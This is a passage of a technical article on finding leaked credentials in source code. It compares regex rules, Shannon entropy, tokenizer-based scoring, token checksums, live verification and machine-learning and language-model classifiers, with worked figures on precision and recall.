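Mishra argues that these characters often follow real credentials. In most programming languages, though, a key written into the code has quotation marks around it, so the character after the key is a quotation mark and Gitleaks finds it. Gitleaks is more likely to miss keys in web addresses, where `&` and the next setting often follow the key, and in lists and logs without quotation marks.

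Mishra did not test later versions of Gitleaks. The tool's developers consider it feature complete and plan only security fixes, according to LinuxLinks' *gitleaks detect secrets git repositories*. TruffleHog showed neither fault, though it recognised fewer types of credential.

### A repair that broke something else

Mishra then tried two ways to repair Autopilot's five faulty rules. Both replace the final `\b` with a condition on the next character:

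```
repair 1   (?=[^\w-]|$)        the next character must not be a letter,
                               digit, underscore or hyphen
repair 2   (?![A-Za-z0-9_])    the next character must not be a letter,
                               digit or underscore
```

Both repairs raised detection to 100% in the hyphen test, and neither added any alerts on the real code in the study. Mishra also tested credentials that end in a letter or digit and are followed by a hyphen, as in `...X-suffix`. The original rules handled these correctly, and repair 2 found them all. With repair 1, the SendGrid and Google Cloud rules missed every one, because the repair forbids a hyphen after the key.

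Some scanners cannot use repair 2 because it relies on a "lookahead", a condition on text that the match does not include. GitLab's guide, for example, forbids lookaheads because the company's regex software does not support them.

The study used synthetic credentials that fit the rules, and real ones may end in a hyphen more or less often than 1 in 64. It also covered only twelve settings. Mishra did not test credentials inside encoded text, for example, and expects to find more faults there.

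Still, the endings that caused the misses are there to stop a rule from reporting a fragment of a longer, harmless string. GitLab recommends word boundaries for this reason but warns that they can cause misses. Its own rules have had similar trouble. A July 2024 change to GitLab's *gitleaks.toml* is titled "Fix broken regular expressions causing false negatives".

A developer who tightens a pattern to reduce noise will see fewer false alerts. The tighter pattern may also miss real secrets, but nobody will notice unless someone tests for this, because a missed secret produces no alert. GitLab's quality guide has the same imbalance, since it requires new rules to reach 70% precision but sets no minimum for recall. It does require tests with secrets in several programming languages and file formats, which should catch some of these misses.

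### Shannon entropy

A regex for a generic secret lets through many ordinary words, so scanners usually add a test for randomness. The standard one is Shannon entropy, named after the mathematician Claude Shannon. It measures how evenly a string's characters are spread, in bits per character:

```
H = − sum over each distinct character of  p × log2(p)
```

Here p is the character's share of the string, and log2 is the base-2 logarithm, so log2(8) is 3 because 2 × 2 × 2 = 8. A string that repeats one character has an entropy of zero. Entropy rises as a string has more distinct characters and as their shares become more equal.

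Take `changeme`. It has eight characters, and the letter "e" appears twice, so its share is 1/4. The other six letters appear once each, with a share of 1/8:

```
"e"                  1/4 × 2        = 0.50
six other letters    6 × (1/8 × 3)  = 2.25
                                 H  = 2.75 bits
```

With the common threshold of 3.5 bits, a scanner drops this placeholder. It also drops `sk_live_11111111111111`, which has an entropy of about 2 because most of its characters are the same. *SecretSifter*, from November 2026, still uses 3.5 as its default.

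The same calculation for other strings shows where the test goes wrong:

| String | Secret? | Length | Entropy | Above 3.5? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| `changeme` | No | 8 | 2.75 | No |
| `otter-Tram-62` (database password) | Yes | 13 | 3.24 | No |
| A Git commit ID | No | 38 | 3.82 | Yes |
| `9f2c41d07be85a36c1f0e7d2b94a6835` (build number) | No | 32 | 4.00 | Yes |
| `ThisIsAReallyLongString` | No | 23 | 4.09 | Yes |
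| A random-looking token | Yes | 47 | 4.12 | Yes |
| `acme_live_7Qm2xT9vLk4RzB8nWc3Yd6` (API key) | Yes | 32 | 4.69 | Yes |
| `abcdefghijklmnopqrstuvwxyz` | No | 26 | 4.70 | Yes |

The commit ID, the long phrase and the 47-character token all come from Basak and colleagues. They give the token an entropy of 4.08 and the phrase 4.11, and conclude that the phrase scores as more random. Recalculating gives 4.12 for the token and 4.09 for the phrase, so the paper appears to have swapped the two values. The swap matters little, because the gap is only 0.03 bits. A threshold between the two values would separate these strings, but it would also miss every key made of hexadecimal characters.

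The alphabet scores highest because entropy depends only on how often each character appears, not on the order of the characters.

### Why no threshold works well

Length is one of two limits on a string's entropy. A string of L characters can have at most L different ones, so its entropy cannot exceed log2(L). The maximum is therefore 3 bits for eight characters and 4 bits for 16, and a string needs at least 12 characters to exceed 3.5 bits.

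The generic rule above accepts values of 10 characters or more, but an entropy threshold of 3.5 drops every value of 10 or 11 characters, however random it is. A 12-character value passes only if no character appears twice. About 32% of random 12-character passwords made from letters and digits meet that condition, so the scanner would miss the rest.

The other ceiling comes from the size of the alphabet. Hexadecimal text uses 16 characters, so its entropy cannot exceed log2(16), or 4 bits. The build number reaches this maximum because each of the 16 characters appears twice. Random hexadecimal strings usually fall a little short. Those with 40 characters, the length of a full Git commit ID, average about 3.7 bits, and nearly all of them exceed a threshold of 3.5.

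Commit IDs, file fingerprints and the random identifiers that programs give to users, orders and sessions pass the entropy test because they are random, or close enough that no test on their characters can tell the difference. Keys issued as 40-character hexadecimal strings have the same range of entropies as commit IDs, so raising the threshold to 4 bits per character would exclude both.

Entropy checks produce more false positives in web code. According to *Secrets That Survive Everything*, they can find credentials in minified code after the variable names have been removed, but they also flag file names that contain hashes, images stored as text, and deliberately scrambled library code.

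### From word lists to tokenizers

Researchers recognized early on that entropy alone was not enough to identify secrets. *How Bad Can It Git?* (2019), a large study of GitHub leaks by Meli, McNiece and Reaves, first searched for distinctive key formats and then filtered the matches. It dropped a string if its entropy was unusual for a secret of its type, if it contained an English word above a certain length, or if it contained an obvious pattern such as a repeated or counting sequence. Basak and colleagues report that the study covered a 13% snapshot of public GitHub repositories and found more than 100,000 secrets. The study also influenced later tools. The *Conjur API Ruby gitleaks config*, a rule file from the security company CyberArk, links to the paper at the top.

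A newer idea replaces entropy with a measure based on tokenizers, the programs that cut text into tokens for language models. Many tokenizers use byte-pair encoding, which starts with single bytes and repeatedly merges the most common neighbouring pair in a large sample of text. Common words become one token, while unusual strings break into many small ones.

*Rare Not Random*, a post by the maintainer of the scanner Betterleaks, turns this into a simple score called token efficiency:

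```
token efficiency = number of characters / number of tokens

lookingatcomputer           17 characters /  3 tokens = 5.7
ghp_xK7mP9qL2wR5nT3vJ8fY    24 characters / 22 tokens = 1.1
```

A low score means the string is unlike ordinary text, and the post suggests treating anything below 2.5 as a possible secret. The score works better than entropy for short passwords. The password `mcjrx4` has six different characters, so its entropy of 2.58 is the maximum for its length, but that is still below the usual threshold for flagging a secret. The tokenizer splits it into four tokens, so its six characters give a score of 1.5, which is low enough to be flagged.

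The post compares the two measures on CredData, a public collection of labelled strings from real repositories. The test skips the search step and measures only how well each filter sorts strings that are already candidates. The word filter drops strings in which words of four or more letters appear more than once.

| Filter | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| Entropy above 3.5 | 21% | 70% |
| Entropy and word filter | 77% | 67% |
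| Token efficiency below 2.5 | 57% | 99% |
| Token efficiency and word filter | 80% | 96% |

Adding the word filter to entropy raises precision from 21% to 77%, so a plain list of English words did more to remove false positives than entropy did. This fits the 2019 design. With the word filter on, token efficiency is only slightly more precise than entropy, and its main advantage is losing far fewer real secrets.

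The full scanner shows the same pattern. Using entropy, Betterleaks found 8,498 of the 12,374 real secrets, with 1,041 false positives. With token efficiency and a lower entropy threshold, it found 10,796, with 1,031 false positives. When it used token efficiency with no entropy test on the generic rule, it found about as many secrets but produced nearly 700 more false positives, so entropy still has some use.

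The tool's author produced these results and chose the cut-off of 2.5 after looking at the same data. The author also used a home-made test script after failing to get the official one to work, and suspects that some of the collection's labels are wrong. The difference in recall is probably too large to result from these choices alone, but an independent test on other code could well find a smaller difference.

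Betterleaks was released in 2026 to replace Gitleaks, whose creator no longer fully controls that project, according to Help Net Security's *Betterleaks*. *Express YourCELf* says that most of Betterleaks' rule-level filters check both a candidate's entropy and its resemblance to ordinary text. In its example, the scanner drops a candidate if its entropy is 3.5 or less or if it looks too much like ordinary text.

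Token efficiency also misclassifies some strings. Passwords such as `password123` and passphrases made of words look like ordinary text, so the filter drops them. Betterleaks also drops any candidate that contains a listed word of five letters or more, which would exclude `otter-Tram-62` if "otter" is on the list. The tokenizer works best on English. It splits the nine-letter Polish word *szczęście* (luck) into four tokens, a score of 2.25, which is low enough to look like a secret.

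Token efficiency also does little to distinguish secrets from random identifiers, because both are rare in ordinary text and break into many small tokens. The post lists `e2aa9ae57d893a1` as a secret that entropy misses and token efficiency catches, but the string could just as well be a shortened commit ID.

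## Checksums and live verification: testing whether a candidate is real

No pattern or entropy threshold can distinguish a random key from a random commit ID unless the issuer has built a difference into the key. Some issuers add a checksum, a few characters computed from the rest of the key, which a scanner can recompute offline. A scanner can also do live verification, which means trying the candidate on the service that would have issued it.

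### GitHub's token format

Many of GitHub's older tokens were strings of 40 hexadecimal characters, the same form as a full Git commit ID. GitHub (2021) described their replacement in *Behind GitHub's new authentication token formats*. A new personal access token still has 40 characters, but they now have a structure:

```
ghp_             prefix: "gh" for GitHub, "p" for personal access token
30 characters    random letters and digits
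6 characters     checksum
```

Other kinds of token have other prefixes, such as `gho_` for tokens that users grant to outside apps and `ghs_` for tokens that apps use on their own behalf. GitHub chose the underscore because Base64, a common way to write binary data as text, doesn't use it, so encoded data is unlikely to match by accident. GitHub expected a false positive rate of 0.5% with the prefix alone, but didn't say in its post what the 0.5% is a share of. It expected the checksum to remove virtually all the remaining false positives.

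The checksum is a CRC32, the output of a standard public formula that turns any text into a 32-bit number. GitHub writes this number in base 62, using the ten digits and the 52 upper- and lower-case letters, and adds zeros at the front if it needs them to fill six characters. Here is the calculation for an invented token with a random part of only nine characters:

```
random part            123456789
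its CRC32              3421780262
the same in base 62    3jZRME
whole token            acme_1234567893jZRME
```

A scanner recomputes the checksum and compares it with the one in the token. KeyHog, a scanner whose code is public, removes `ghp_`, computes the CRC32 of the 30 random characters that follow and checks it against the last six. Changing any one of those 30 characters changes the CRC32, so a real token with a typing error also fails.

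### How often a lookalike passes

A 32-bit checksum has 2^32 possible values, or about 4.3 billion, so a random value is right about once in 4.3 billion tries. A single check digit, like the last digit of a payment card number, is right once in ten. For a million random lookalikes, that gives:

| Check | Chance of passing | Expected passes |
|---|---|---|
| One decimal digit | 1 in 10 | 100,000 |
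| 16 bits | 1 in 65,536 | 15 |
| 32 bits | 1 in 4.3 billion | 0.0002 |

GitHub's tokens do slightly better because they write the checksum as six base-62 characters. Six such characters can form about 56.8 billion strings, and only one is right for a given random part, so six random letters and digits pass about once in that many tries.

The base rate hardly matters with a 32-bit checksum. Even if only one in a million strings of the right form were a real token, a check that passed every real one would have a precision of about 99.98%. This assumes that the lookalikes are random, which isn't true of some of them.

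### What a checksum cannot rule out

The checksum formula needs no secret key, so anyone can produce a token with a correct checksum. A programmer might do so for a test or a documentation example, and the scanner would accept it. A revoked token also passes, because revoking it changes GitHub's records but not the string. Review Board (2021), a code review tool, added the check the day after GitHub's post, and its developers noted that the check could not tell active tokens from inactive ones.

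Many secrets have no checksum, including the passwords people make up and the connection strings that contain them. Older keys can lack one too. GitHub urged users in *Authentication token format updates are generally available* (2021) to reset their tokens so that its scanner could detect them, but tokens that weren't reset kept their old format.

GitHub (2026) announced in April that it would again change the format of some tokens. Tokens for installed apps, which start with `ghs_` and include the `GITHUB_TOKEN` that GitHub gives to automated jobs, would become much longer, at about 520 characters. Each new token consists of the prefix, the app's number, an underscore and a JSON Web Token, the login format described earlier. The rollout began on 27 April and was due to reach all such apps by late June. It excluded personal access tokens and the version of GitHub that companies run on their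 own servers.

GitHub signs the new tokens, but outside programs cannot check the signature, and neither of its notices mentions a six-character checksum. An outside scanner can therefore test the form of these tokens but has no offline proof that GitHub issued them. The notice also warns that a pattern like `ghs_[A-Za-z0-9]{36}` may not match them. In a follow-up in May, GitHub (2026) recommended a pattern that covers both formats:

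```
ghs_[A-Za-z0-9\.\-_]{36,}
```

This pattern is much looser, since it would accept `ghs_` followed by 36 dots. A scanner can recover some of the lost precision by counting dots. The new tokens have exactly two, while the older ones have none and can still be checked by checksum.

### Which issuers and scanners use checksums

Tokens for npm, the main JavaScript package registry, also end in a six-character CRC32 checksum, according to GitHub's *Announcing npm’s new access token format*. Project Awesome's *Kingfisher*, a directory entry for a scanner from the database company MongoDB, lists checksum support for GitHub, the data-streaming company Confluent and the API management company Zuplo. The monitoring company Datadog uses checksums for some types of secret to confirm that a finding is not a false positive, but users don't see the result, according to its *Secret Validation*.

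Other organisations have trouble copying GitHub's design. The Apache Software Foundation's *Draft ASF token standard FAQ*, written for the foundation's planned token format, says that GitHub has not documented its internal practices or compatibility with its scanner well. KeyHog's developers seem to have had the same difficulty. GitHub's newer "fine-grained" tokens have two random-looking parts, and KeyHog accepts a token if the checksum matches either both parts together or the second part alone.

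Kingfisher lets users write checksum rules themselves. MongoDB's *Writing Custom Rules for Kingfisher* gives this pair of formulas for a GitHub-style token:

```
actual      {{ MATCH | suffix: 6 }}            the last six characters
expected    {{ BODY | crc32 | base62: 6 }}     what they should be
```

If a token's checksum doesn't match the computed one, Kingfisher drops the candidate and records the reason only in a detailed log. One of its settings lets the rule accept older tokens that have no checksum. KeyHog keeps a token that fails the check but gives it low confidence. That seems safer, because if an issuer changed its checksum formula, Kingfisher would drop real tokens and few users would notice.

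In August 2026, MongoDB replaced Kingfisher's built-in rules with those of Betterleaks and a few from another project. Custom rules in the old format still work. The release notes, *Kingfisher v2.0.0*, list live validation among the features kept but do not mention checksums.

### How live verification works

TruffleHog, the scanner made by Truffle Security, can recognise more than 800 types of secret and has a live test for each. Leon, in *How TruffleHog Verifies Secrets*, describes the process, which goes roughly like this:

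1. A pattern picks out a candidate and indicates which service probably issued it.
2. TruffleHog chooses a request to that service that changes no data and creates nothing the owner would have to pay for.
3. It sends the request with the candidate as the credential.
4. It reads the reply to see whether the service accepted the credential.

TruffleHog tests a candidate secret for Doppler, a service that stores companies' secrets, by requesting basic profile information about the account. It tests an Amazon key by sending a `GetCallerIdentity` request, which returns the identity the key belongs to. The network company Tailscale has built an endpoint (an address for requests) solely for such tests.

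The last step is hard because services indicate a valid key in different ways. A status code of 200 in a web service's reply normally means success. Zenscrape, a service for collecting data from websites, also replies 429, "too many requests", when a valid key has used up its allowance, so either code means that the key works. The payment company Braintree replies 200 to almost everything, so TruffleHog has to read the text of the reply to find out whether the key is valid.

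Services also change their replies. In a discussion of TruffleHog's code for OpenAI keys, the contributor rgmz (2024) argued that only documented status codes should count as success. An unexpected change would then show up as an error instead of a false positive.

Some credentials need more than a web request. To test a database password, TruffleHog builds a connection string, loads the right software and tries to connect. If the encryption settings cause an error, it adjusts them and tries again, since the password may still be right. A private key often has no issuer that can verify it, so TruffleHog compares it with the public keys of millions of GitHub users and billions of website certificates, according to Truffle Security's manual, *TruffleHog*.

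### Verified, rejected and could not check

A finding is verified if the service accepts the credential and rejected if the service refuses it. A rejected string may be a revoked key or may never have been a credential. Sometimes the scanner gets no usable response because the network is down, the service is failing or the scanner lacks information it needs.

A live check that fails to complete does not show that the candidate is a false positive. If a payment company's servers are down for an hour, every working key for that company will fail the check, and a scanner that hides those findings will miss real secrets.

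TruffleHog labels each finding "verified", "unverified" or "unknown". "Unknown" means that the test ended in an error. "Unverified" can mean either that a service refused the credential or that TruffleHog never tried it because the user had switched verification off. For automated checks on new code, the manual suggests showing verified and unknown findings. According to rgmz, who proposed showing all findings by default, users who hide too many get confused and often ask why TruffleHog didn't find their secret.

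KeyHog keeps a rejected credential in the report, because a developer still wrote it into a file at some point, but lowers its severity by one level. If verification ends in an error, the severity stays the same.

These verdicts also go out of date. Truffle Security retested more than 22,000 verified secrets on the code-hosting sites GitLab and Bitbucket after six months. It found that 80.9% still worked, so almost one verdict in five was no longer true.

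A verified key may also be bait, planted to warn its owner when someone uses it. The example in TruffleHog's manual is an Amazon key that passes verification, but the account name in the output shows it came from Canarytokens, a service that makes such keys. A scanner can trigger the warning by testing the key, just as a thief would by using it.

A checksum shows that a string is well formed, and live verification shows that it works now. For tokens with a checksum, and for a password without one, the results would be:

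| Candidate | Checksum | Live verification |
|---|---|---|
| Random string in the token's form | Fails | Rejected |
| Documentation example with a correct checksum | Passes | Rejected |
| Revoked token | Passes | Rejected |
| Working token | Passes | Verified |
| Working token during an outage | Passes | Could not check |
| Password for a database on a private network | Has none | Could not check from outside |

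The two tests work well together because the checksum takes very little computation and removes random strings before the scanner sends any requests. Kingfisher runs its lightweight filters first and its live tests last, and MongoDB's *Kingfisher* reports that a scan of GitLab's entire main repository needed only 17 web requests for validation.

### What live verification costs

Live verification takes time and needs a network connection, which some build systems block. Providers also limit how many requests they accept, so a scan with thousands of candidates for one provider may exceed its limit. Another scanner, pleno-dlp, installs a check for coding agents that runs offline with verification switched off.

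The tests need constant maintenance as well, because a test may stop working when the provider changes its API. Leon points out that Truffle Security also has to keep valid test credentials for about 800 products that it otherwise doesn't need.

Live verification also sends the credential to another company. MongoDB's *Introducing Kingfisher* (2025) says that secrets "never leave the environment" because the scanner runs on the user's own machines, but this cannot be strictly true if the scanner has to present the credential to the service. The company that issued the credential already knows it, but a scanner that misidentifies the issuer sends it to a stranger. This is more likely with keys that have no distinctive format, and by default TruffleHog does not test similar credentials across several detectors. Compass Security's *Secrets Verification*, a guide to a scanner for build systems,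 advises users to turn verification off if they have privacy concerns or don't want to reveal what they are doing.

Some tests also have side effects. MongoDB's example rule for Anthropic keys sends a short prompt to a Claude model and asks it to respond only with "success". If the key works, its owner pays a tiny amount for the reply.

An outside scanner often can't reach self-hosted services, and an attacker can use a scanner inside the company's network to probe that network. Before version 2.0 of the scanner Kingfisher, an attacker could put a made-up database address in a file. When Kingfisher scanned the file, it would try to connect to that address inside the network, and its report would show whether anything answered. Version 2.0 blocks such connections unless the user allows them, so by default it cannot verify passwords for internal databases. Many internal services also use certificates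 that outside software doesn't trust, and Kingfisher checks credentials for those services only if both the detection rule and the user permit it.

Some keys cannot be tested alone. An Amazon secret key needs its access key ID, which MongoDB's *Basic Scanning* shows users how to supply by hand. An admin key for the search company Algolia needs an application ID, because the ID is part of the web address that receives the request:

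```
https://APPID-dsn.algolia.net/1/keys
```

In automatic scans, Kingfisher looks for the ID in the same file or other piece of text as the key. If a developer keeps the two in separate files, as many do with settings and secrets, Kingfisher cannot fill in `APPID`.

### How much verification changes the alerts

The clearest measurement is from 2023. Basak and colleagues ran TruffleHog on the SecretBench collection with and without the option to show only verified findings:

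| | All findings | Verified only |
|---|---|---|
| Alerts | 90,982 | 611 |
| Precision | 6% | 90% |
| Correct alerts | 5,426 | about 550 |
| Wrong alerts | 85,556 | about 60 |

The study gives the number of alerts and the precision for both runs, and the approximate counts in the last two rows are calculated from them. Verification removed more than 99.9% of the wrong alerts but also about 90% of the correct ones. The 90% figure probably overstates the loss of dangerous secrets, because many of the hand-labelled secrets had likely stopped working by the time of the test. The study doesn't report how many of the removed secrets still worked.

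About one in ten verified findings was wrong. One was a dummy address with the word "password" in place of a real password. A server that replies "success" to any password could cause this kind of error. The study also found that TruffleHog did not report working secrets when it could not reach the service. The current version can show these as "unknown", so a repeat of the test that included them would probably miss fewer real secrets.

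Secrets that no scanner can test are a larger gap. GitGuardian's *The State of Secrets Sprawl Report 2026* (2026) estimates that 46% of critical leaked secrets have no validation test, so a team that looked only at verified findings would miss almost half of them. That share depends on how GitGuardian scores what is critical. Kingfisher had a similar gap before its rules changed, when 484 of its 942 rules, or 51%, had live validation, according to a 2026 review by AppSec Santa.

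A company can test some of these secrets against its own records. *Sniffing for Codebase Secret Leaks with Known Production Secrets in Industry* (2020) describes a scanner that takes the real credentials from a company's secret managers, the programs that store them, and searches the code for exact copies. The scanner works for passwords as well as API keys, and its developers expected very few false positives. But it finds only secrets stored in a manager, and a developer who types a password straight into the code may never have stored it there.

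## Machine learning and language models: judging a candidate by its context

A password that a person made up has no built-in checksum to verify, and an outside scanner can't test it on a private database. But a programmer who finds `otter-Tram-62` in a settings file will recognise it as a password immediately, because it is labelled as one and the file configures a live system. Some scanners now use machine learning to make the same kind of judgement.

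### What the surroundings reveal

Most of these scanners work in two steps. Regular expressions pick out candidates, and a trained model then scores each one. The model usually receives the string, its variable name, the file path and some of the code around it. Here is one string in four invented places:

```
config/production.yml   db_password: otter-Tram-62
docs/setup.md           db_password: otter-Tram-62   # example, choose your own
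tests/test_login.py     assert not login("guest", "otter-Tram-62")
src/version.py          build_name = "otter-Tram-62"
```

The first is probably a live password. The second is an example for readers, the third is a wrong password that the program should refuse, and the fourth is the name of a build. Entropy is the same in all four places, so it can't distinguish them.

Developers train the model on candidates that people have labelled as real or false, rather than writing rules for such cases. Training adjusts the model's internal numbers until its scores fit the labels. The scanner then raises an alert for every candidate that scores above a threshold. Lowering the threshold catches more secrets but also produces more false positives.

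Context matters most for plain passwords, because a password can be any string. GitHub's *Clearer names for secret scanning detector types* (2026) lists private keys, connection strings and passwords as generic secrets, but patterns can find the first two because a private key has a header line and a connection string has a form like `postgresql://`. Context also helps with keys that look like something else, such as a 32-character hexadecimal key next to a build number, and with well-formed private keys that exist only for tests.

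The model judges only the candidates that the patterns find, so if the patterns find 80% of the secrets and the model accepts 97.5% of those, the scanner finds 78%. A language model could read whole files instead, but this introduces other errors. In *Can Open-Source LLM Agents Replace Static Application Security Testing Tools?* (2026), agents built on open-source language models reported `calendar.MONDAY`, Python's built-in constant for a day of the week, as a hard-coded secret. They also commonly flagged "dotenv", a method programmers use to keep secrets out of their code by loading them from a separate file.

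### Earlier classifiers

In 2020, Saha and colleagues collected candidates from GitHub with regular expressions and described each by yes-or-no features, such as character patterns and entropy. Several simple models scored each candidate, and the classifier combined their scores. It reached an F1 of 0.867, according to *Secret Breach Detection in Source Code with Large Language Models* (Rahman, Wahab and colleagues, 2025). F1 combines precision and recall in one number:

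```
F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)
```

With a precision of 90% and a recall of 80%, F1 is 0.85. It is high only if both are high.

Feng and colleagues later used neural networks to find 142,479 passwords in 64,045 GitHub repositories, according to *How Your Credentials Are Leaked by LLM Agent Skills* (2026). But good results in papers did not always carry over to products. In the 2023 comparison by Basak and colleagues, two commercial scanners that used machine learning had a precision of only 25% and 1%.

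One reason may be that the training examples differ from real text. *WildCode Revisited* (2025) searched chatbot conversations about code for leaked keys. Regular expressions picked out 1,380 conversations, and a classifier then removed placeholders, but it had been trained on equal numbers of invented secrets and invented placeholders. The researchers checked 209 conversations by hand and found real secrets in 111. If those 209 were the ones the classifier had let through, as seems likely, its precision was 53%.

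### AssetHarvester: following a password to its database

*AssetHarvester* (Basak, English and colleagues, 2024) describes a scanner that has no trained model but uses context in a more exact way. It looks for the database that a password opens. In this invented example, the two are in different files:

```
common.py   pwd = "otter-Tram-62"

app.py      connect(host="db.example.com", user="billing", password=common.pwd)
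```

AssetHarvester uses data flow analysis, which follows a value through a program from the line that defines it to the function that uses it. Here the value reaches the `password` argument of a function that opens a database, so the string is a password, whatever its entropy. The same call gives the database's address.

The address also shows how much the password matters. In one of the paper's examples, `123456` protects a customer database on a public address. In another, a much stronger password protects a test database that only the developer's own machine can reach. A filter that used only the strings would probably drop `123456`, even though it is the dangerous one, and keep the stronger password, which is harmless.

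In a sample of 100 pairs, the password and the address were in the same string 54 times, elsewhere on the same line 20 times, on different lines of one file 19 times and in different files 7 times. AssetHarvester also uses regular expressions for connection strings and, when its other methods fail, searches the three lines above and below a password for an address. In a collection of 1,791 pairs, it found 1,626 and reported 34 incorrect pairs. The search of nearby lines produced 25 of those 34, and data flow analysis alone produced none.

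The developers also compared AssetHarvester with nine ordinary scanners on database secrets. It had a precision of 92% and a recall of 90%, while no other scanner exceeded 49% precision or 40% recall. The comparison favours AssetHarvester, because its developers worked out the search rules from the same collection. When they tried it on 15 other repositories and wrote to the programmers responsible, 15 of the 18 who replied agreed with the finding. The data flow analysis covers only Python. For Microsoft's SQL Server, which programs in other languages often use, AssetHarvester found 8 of 25 pairs.

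### A language model trained to recognise secrets

Rahman, Wahab and colleagues tested whether a language model could learn the second step without any such analysis. They used SecretBench, the labelled collection from the earlier tool comparison. Its 97,479 candidates were found with 761 regular expressions, and people confirmed 15,084 of them as secrets. For each candidate, the model received the string and about 200 characters of the code around it, and had to answer "Secret" or "Non-sensitive".

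The researchers first tried two large models, GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3, with instructions alone and then with solved examples in the prompt. They also fine-tuned five smaller open models, which means that they trained them further on this one task, with 12,000 secrets and 12,000 non-secrets. The test set had another 1,500 of each. These are some of the F1 scores:

| Model | No examples | Several examples | Fine-tuned |
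|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.84 | 0.94 | Not tested |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 0.84 | 0.88 | Not tested |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.41 | 0.79 | 0.985 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.50 | 0.76 | 0.982 |
| DeepSeek 7B | 0.41 | 0.46 | 0.947 |

After fine-tuning, a model small enough for a single graphics card beat a much larger one given only a few examples. Widening the window to 300 characters raised Llama's score slightly, to 0.988. All these models are from 2024 or earlier, and current ones may need less training to do as well.

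The score of 0.985 is probably higher than it would be on new code, because SecretBench contains many copies of the same secrets. Rahman and colleagues picked their examples at random and don't mention keeping copies of a secret in the same set, so many secrets in the test set were probably also in the training set.

The test also provides little evidence about password detection. SecretBench labels only 150 of its secrets, or 1%, as passwords, so the test set had perhaps 15. About 92% of SecretBench's secrets are private keys, API keys and authentication tokens, many of which a pattern could match.

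### The same model when real secrets are rare

Half of the candidates in the test were secrets, a far higher share than in practice. The paper gives the error counts for the best model, Llama, so its precision at other base rates can be calculated. Llama flagged 4 of the 1,500 non-secrets, for a false positive rate of 0.27%, and missed 37 of the 1,500 secrets, for a recall of 97.5%.

The next table applies the precision formula to 100,000 candidates. The last column does the same for an earlier classifier from *Using Bigrams to Detect Leaked Secrets in Source Code*, which had a false positive rate of 2.4% and missed 1.9% of secrets.

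| Share of candidates that are secrets | Llama: secrets found | Llama: false positives | Llama: precision | Bigram classifier: precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 48,767 | 133 | 99.7% | 98% |
| 15.5% | 15,118 | 225 | 98.5% | 88% |
| 3.4% | 3,316 | 258 | 93% | 59% |
| 1% | 975 | 264 | 79% | 29% |
| 0.1% | 98 | 266 | 27% | 4% |

At a base rate of 1%, most of Llama's alerts would be right and most of the bigram classifier's would be wrong, even though the two classifiers seem almost equally good on a balanced test.

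Three of these base rates come from real collections. In SecretBench, 15.5% of the candidates are secrets. In *Argus* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2025), people checked 2,000 of TruffleHog's alerts on public repositories and found that fewer than 3.4% were real leaks. In the study of 10 million websites described earlier, only 0.09% of the candidates were working keys.

Llama's figures are uncertain because they are based on only four errors. The true false positive rate could easily be anywhere from 0.07% to 0.7%, and precision at a 1% base rate anywhere from about 59% to 93%.

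Rahman and colleagues also trained the models on a more realistic mix, in which about 16% of the examples were secrets, and Llama's F1 fell only to 0.973. They take this as evidence that such models suit settings where secrets are rare. But the test set was still half secrets, so the result doesn't show what share of alerts would be correct in those settings.

The balanced test can also mislead a team as to which error to worry about. Llama missed nine secrets for every false positive it raised in that test, but at a base rate of 1%, it would raise about ten false positives for every secret it missed.

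### Argus: several language models and the whole project

A window of 200 characters can't show whether a program uses a key that sits in a file of its own. Argus, the scanner that Wang and colleagues built, can search the rest of the project. TruffleHog proposes the candidates, and a group of agents based on OpenAI's GPT-4o checks each one at up to three levels:

1. The string itself. Argus looks for placeholders such as `username:password` and for formats that are incomplete, such as a database address without a login.
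2. The text around it. A key in a tutorial may come with a sentence that calls it an example.
3. The rest of the project. In the paper's example, a private key stands alone in a file, but a program called `pay.py` loads it to make payments, so Argus reports it as a real leak.

Another agent, the "Commander", decides after each check whether to go on to the next.

The main test had 97 cases from public projects. Argus reached 96.4% precision and 94.6% recall, which corresponds to finding 53 of 56 secrets with two false positives. (The paper also gives the number of secrets as 57.) GPT-4o alone, with a single prompt, found 52 secrets but raised 20 false positives. Most of the gain came from the third level. Argus got 75 of the 97 cases right with the first two levels and 92 with all three.

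However, more than half of these cases were real secrets. Two errors among the 41 harmless cases is a false positive rate of about 5%. Wang and colleagues found that 3.4% of TruffleHog's alerts were real secrets, and at that base rate, precision would be about 41%. Because the sample is so small, the true precision could be as low as 17% or as high as 85%.

In a second test, Wang and colleagues chose 20 false secrets from ten well-known projects, among them private keys that the container software Moby uses only in its tests. Argus rejected all 20, GPT-4o rejected 11 and the commercial scanner SpectralOps rejected 12. The paper concludes that Argus "completely filters out false positives", but Argus produced two in the paper's larger test. A scanner that wrongly accepted 14% of harmless candidates would still have about a 5% chance of rejecting all 20. None of the 20 was a real secret, so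 a program that rejected everything would also have had a perfect score.

### GitHub's password detector

GitHub's AI detector has had far more use than any of these research systems. The first version sent a file's contents to GPT-3.5-Turbo, an OpenAI model, and asked it to find passwords. According to GitHub's *Finding leaked passwords with AI*, this version did fairly well on GitHub's own test cases but would "fail spectacularly" in some customers' repositories because the model had trouble with unusual file types.

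Asking the model the same question several times made the answers more consistent but not more precise. Having a larger model, GPT-4, check the findings improved precision without lowering recall, but it needed more computing power. Before the general release in October 2024, GitHub rescanned some customers' repositories with the improved version. False positives fell by up to 94%, and the scanner lost very few real passwords. This drop was measured against GitHub's earlier preview, so it doesn't show what share of the remaining alerts were correct.

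A later change added a language model that checks the detector's findings. GitHub's *Making secret scanning more trustworthy* explains that this model receives a few selected facts about how the program uses the value, such as whether a variable that holds it ends up in a login header or a database connection. It doesn't read the whole file. The check removed 75.76% of the alerts that customers had confirmed as false positives.

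That test can't show how many real secrets the check would also remove, because it contained only alerts that customers had marked as false. Some of those marks may also have been wrong. GitHub's *How to evaluate LLMs before production* warns that developers close alerts for many reasons, such as accepting the risk or wanting to get on with their work. If a developer had marked a real password as false to get rid of the alert, the test would have counted it as a success when the check removed that alert.

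The same post reports a better-designed test, on a dataset that GitHub tried to keep close to real use. The language model cut false positives by 95% while recall stayed within a limit GitHub had set in advance, which the post doesn't specify. Precision after such a cut depends on the precision before it. If 34 of every 1,000 alerts were real, as in the sample of TruffleHog's alerts, and the model kept all 34, a 95% cut would leave about 48 false positives and a precision of 41%.

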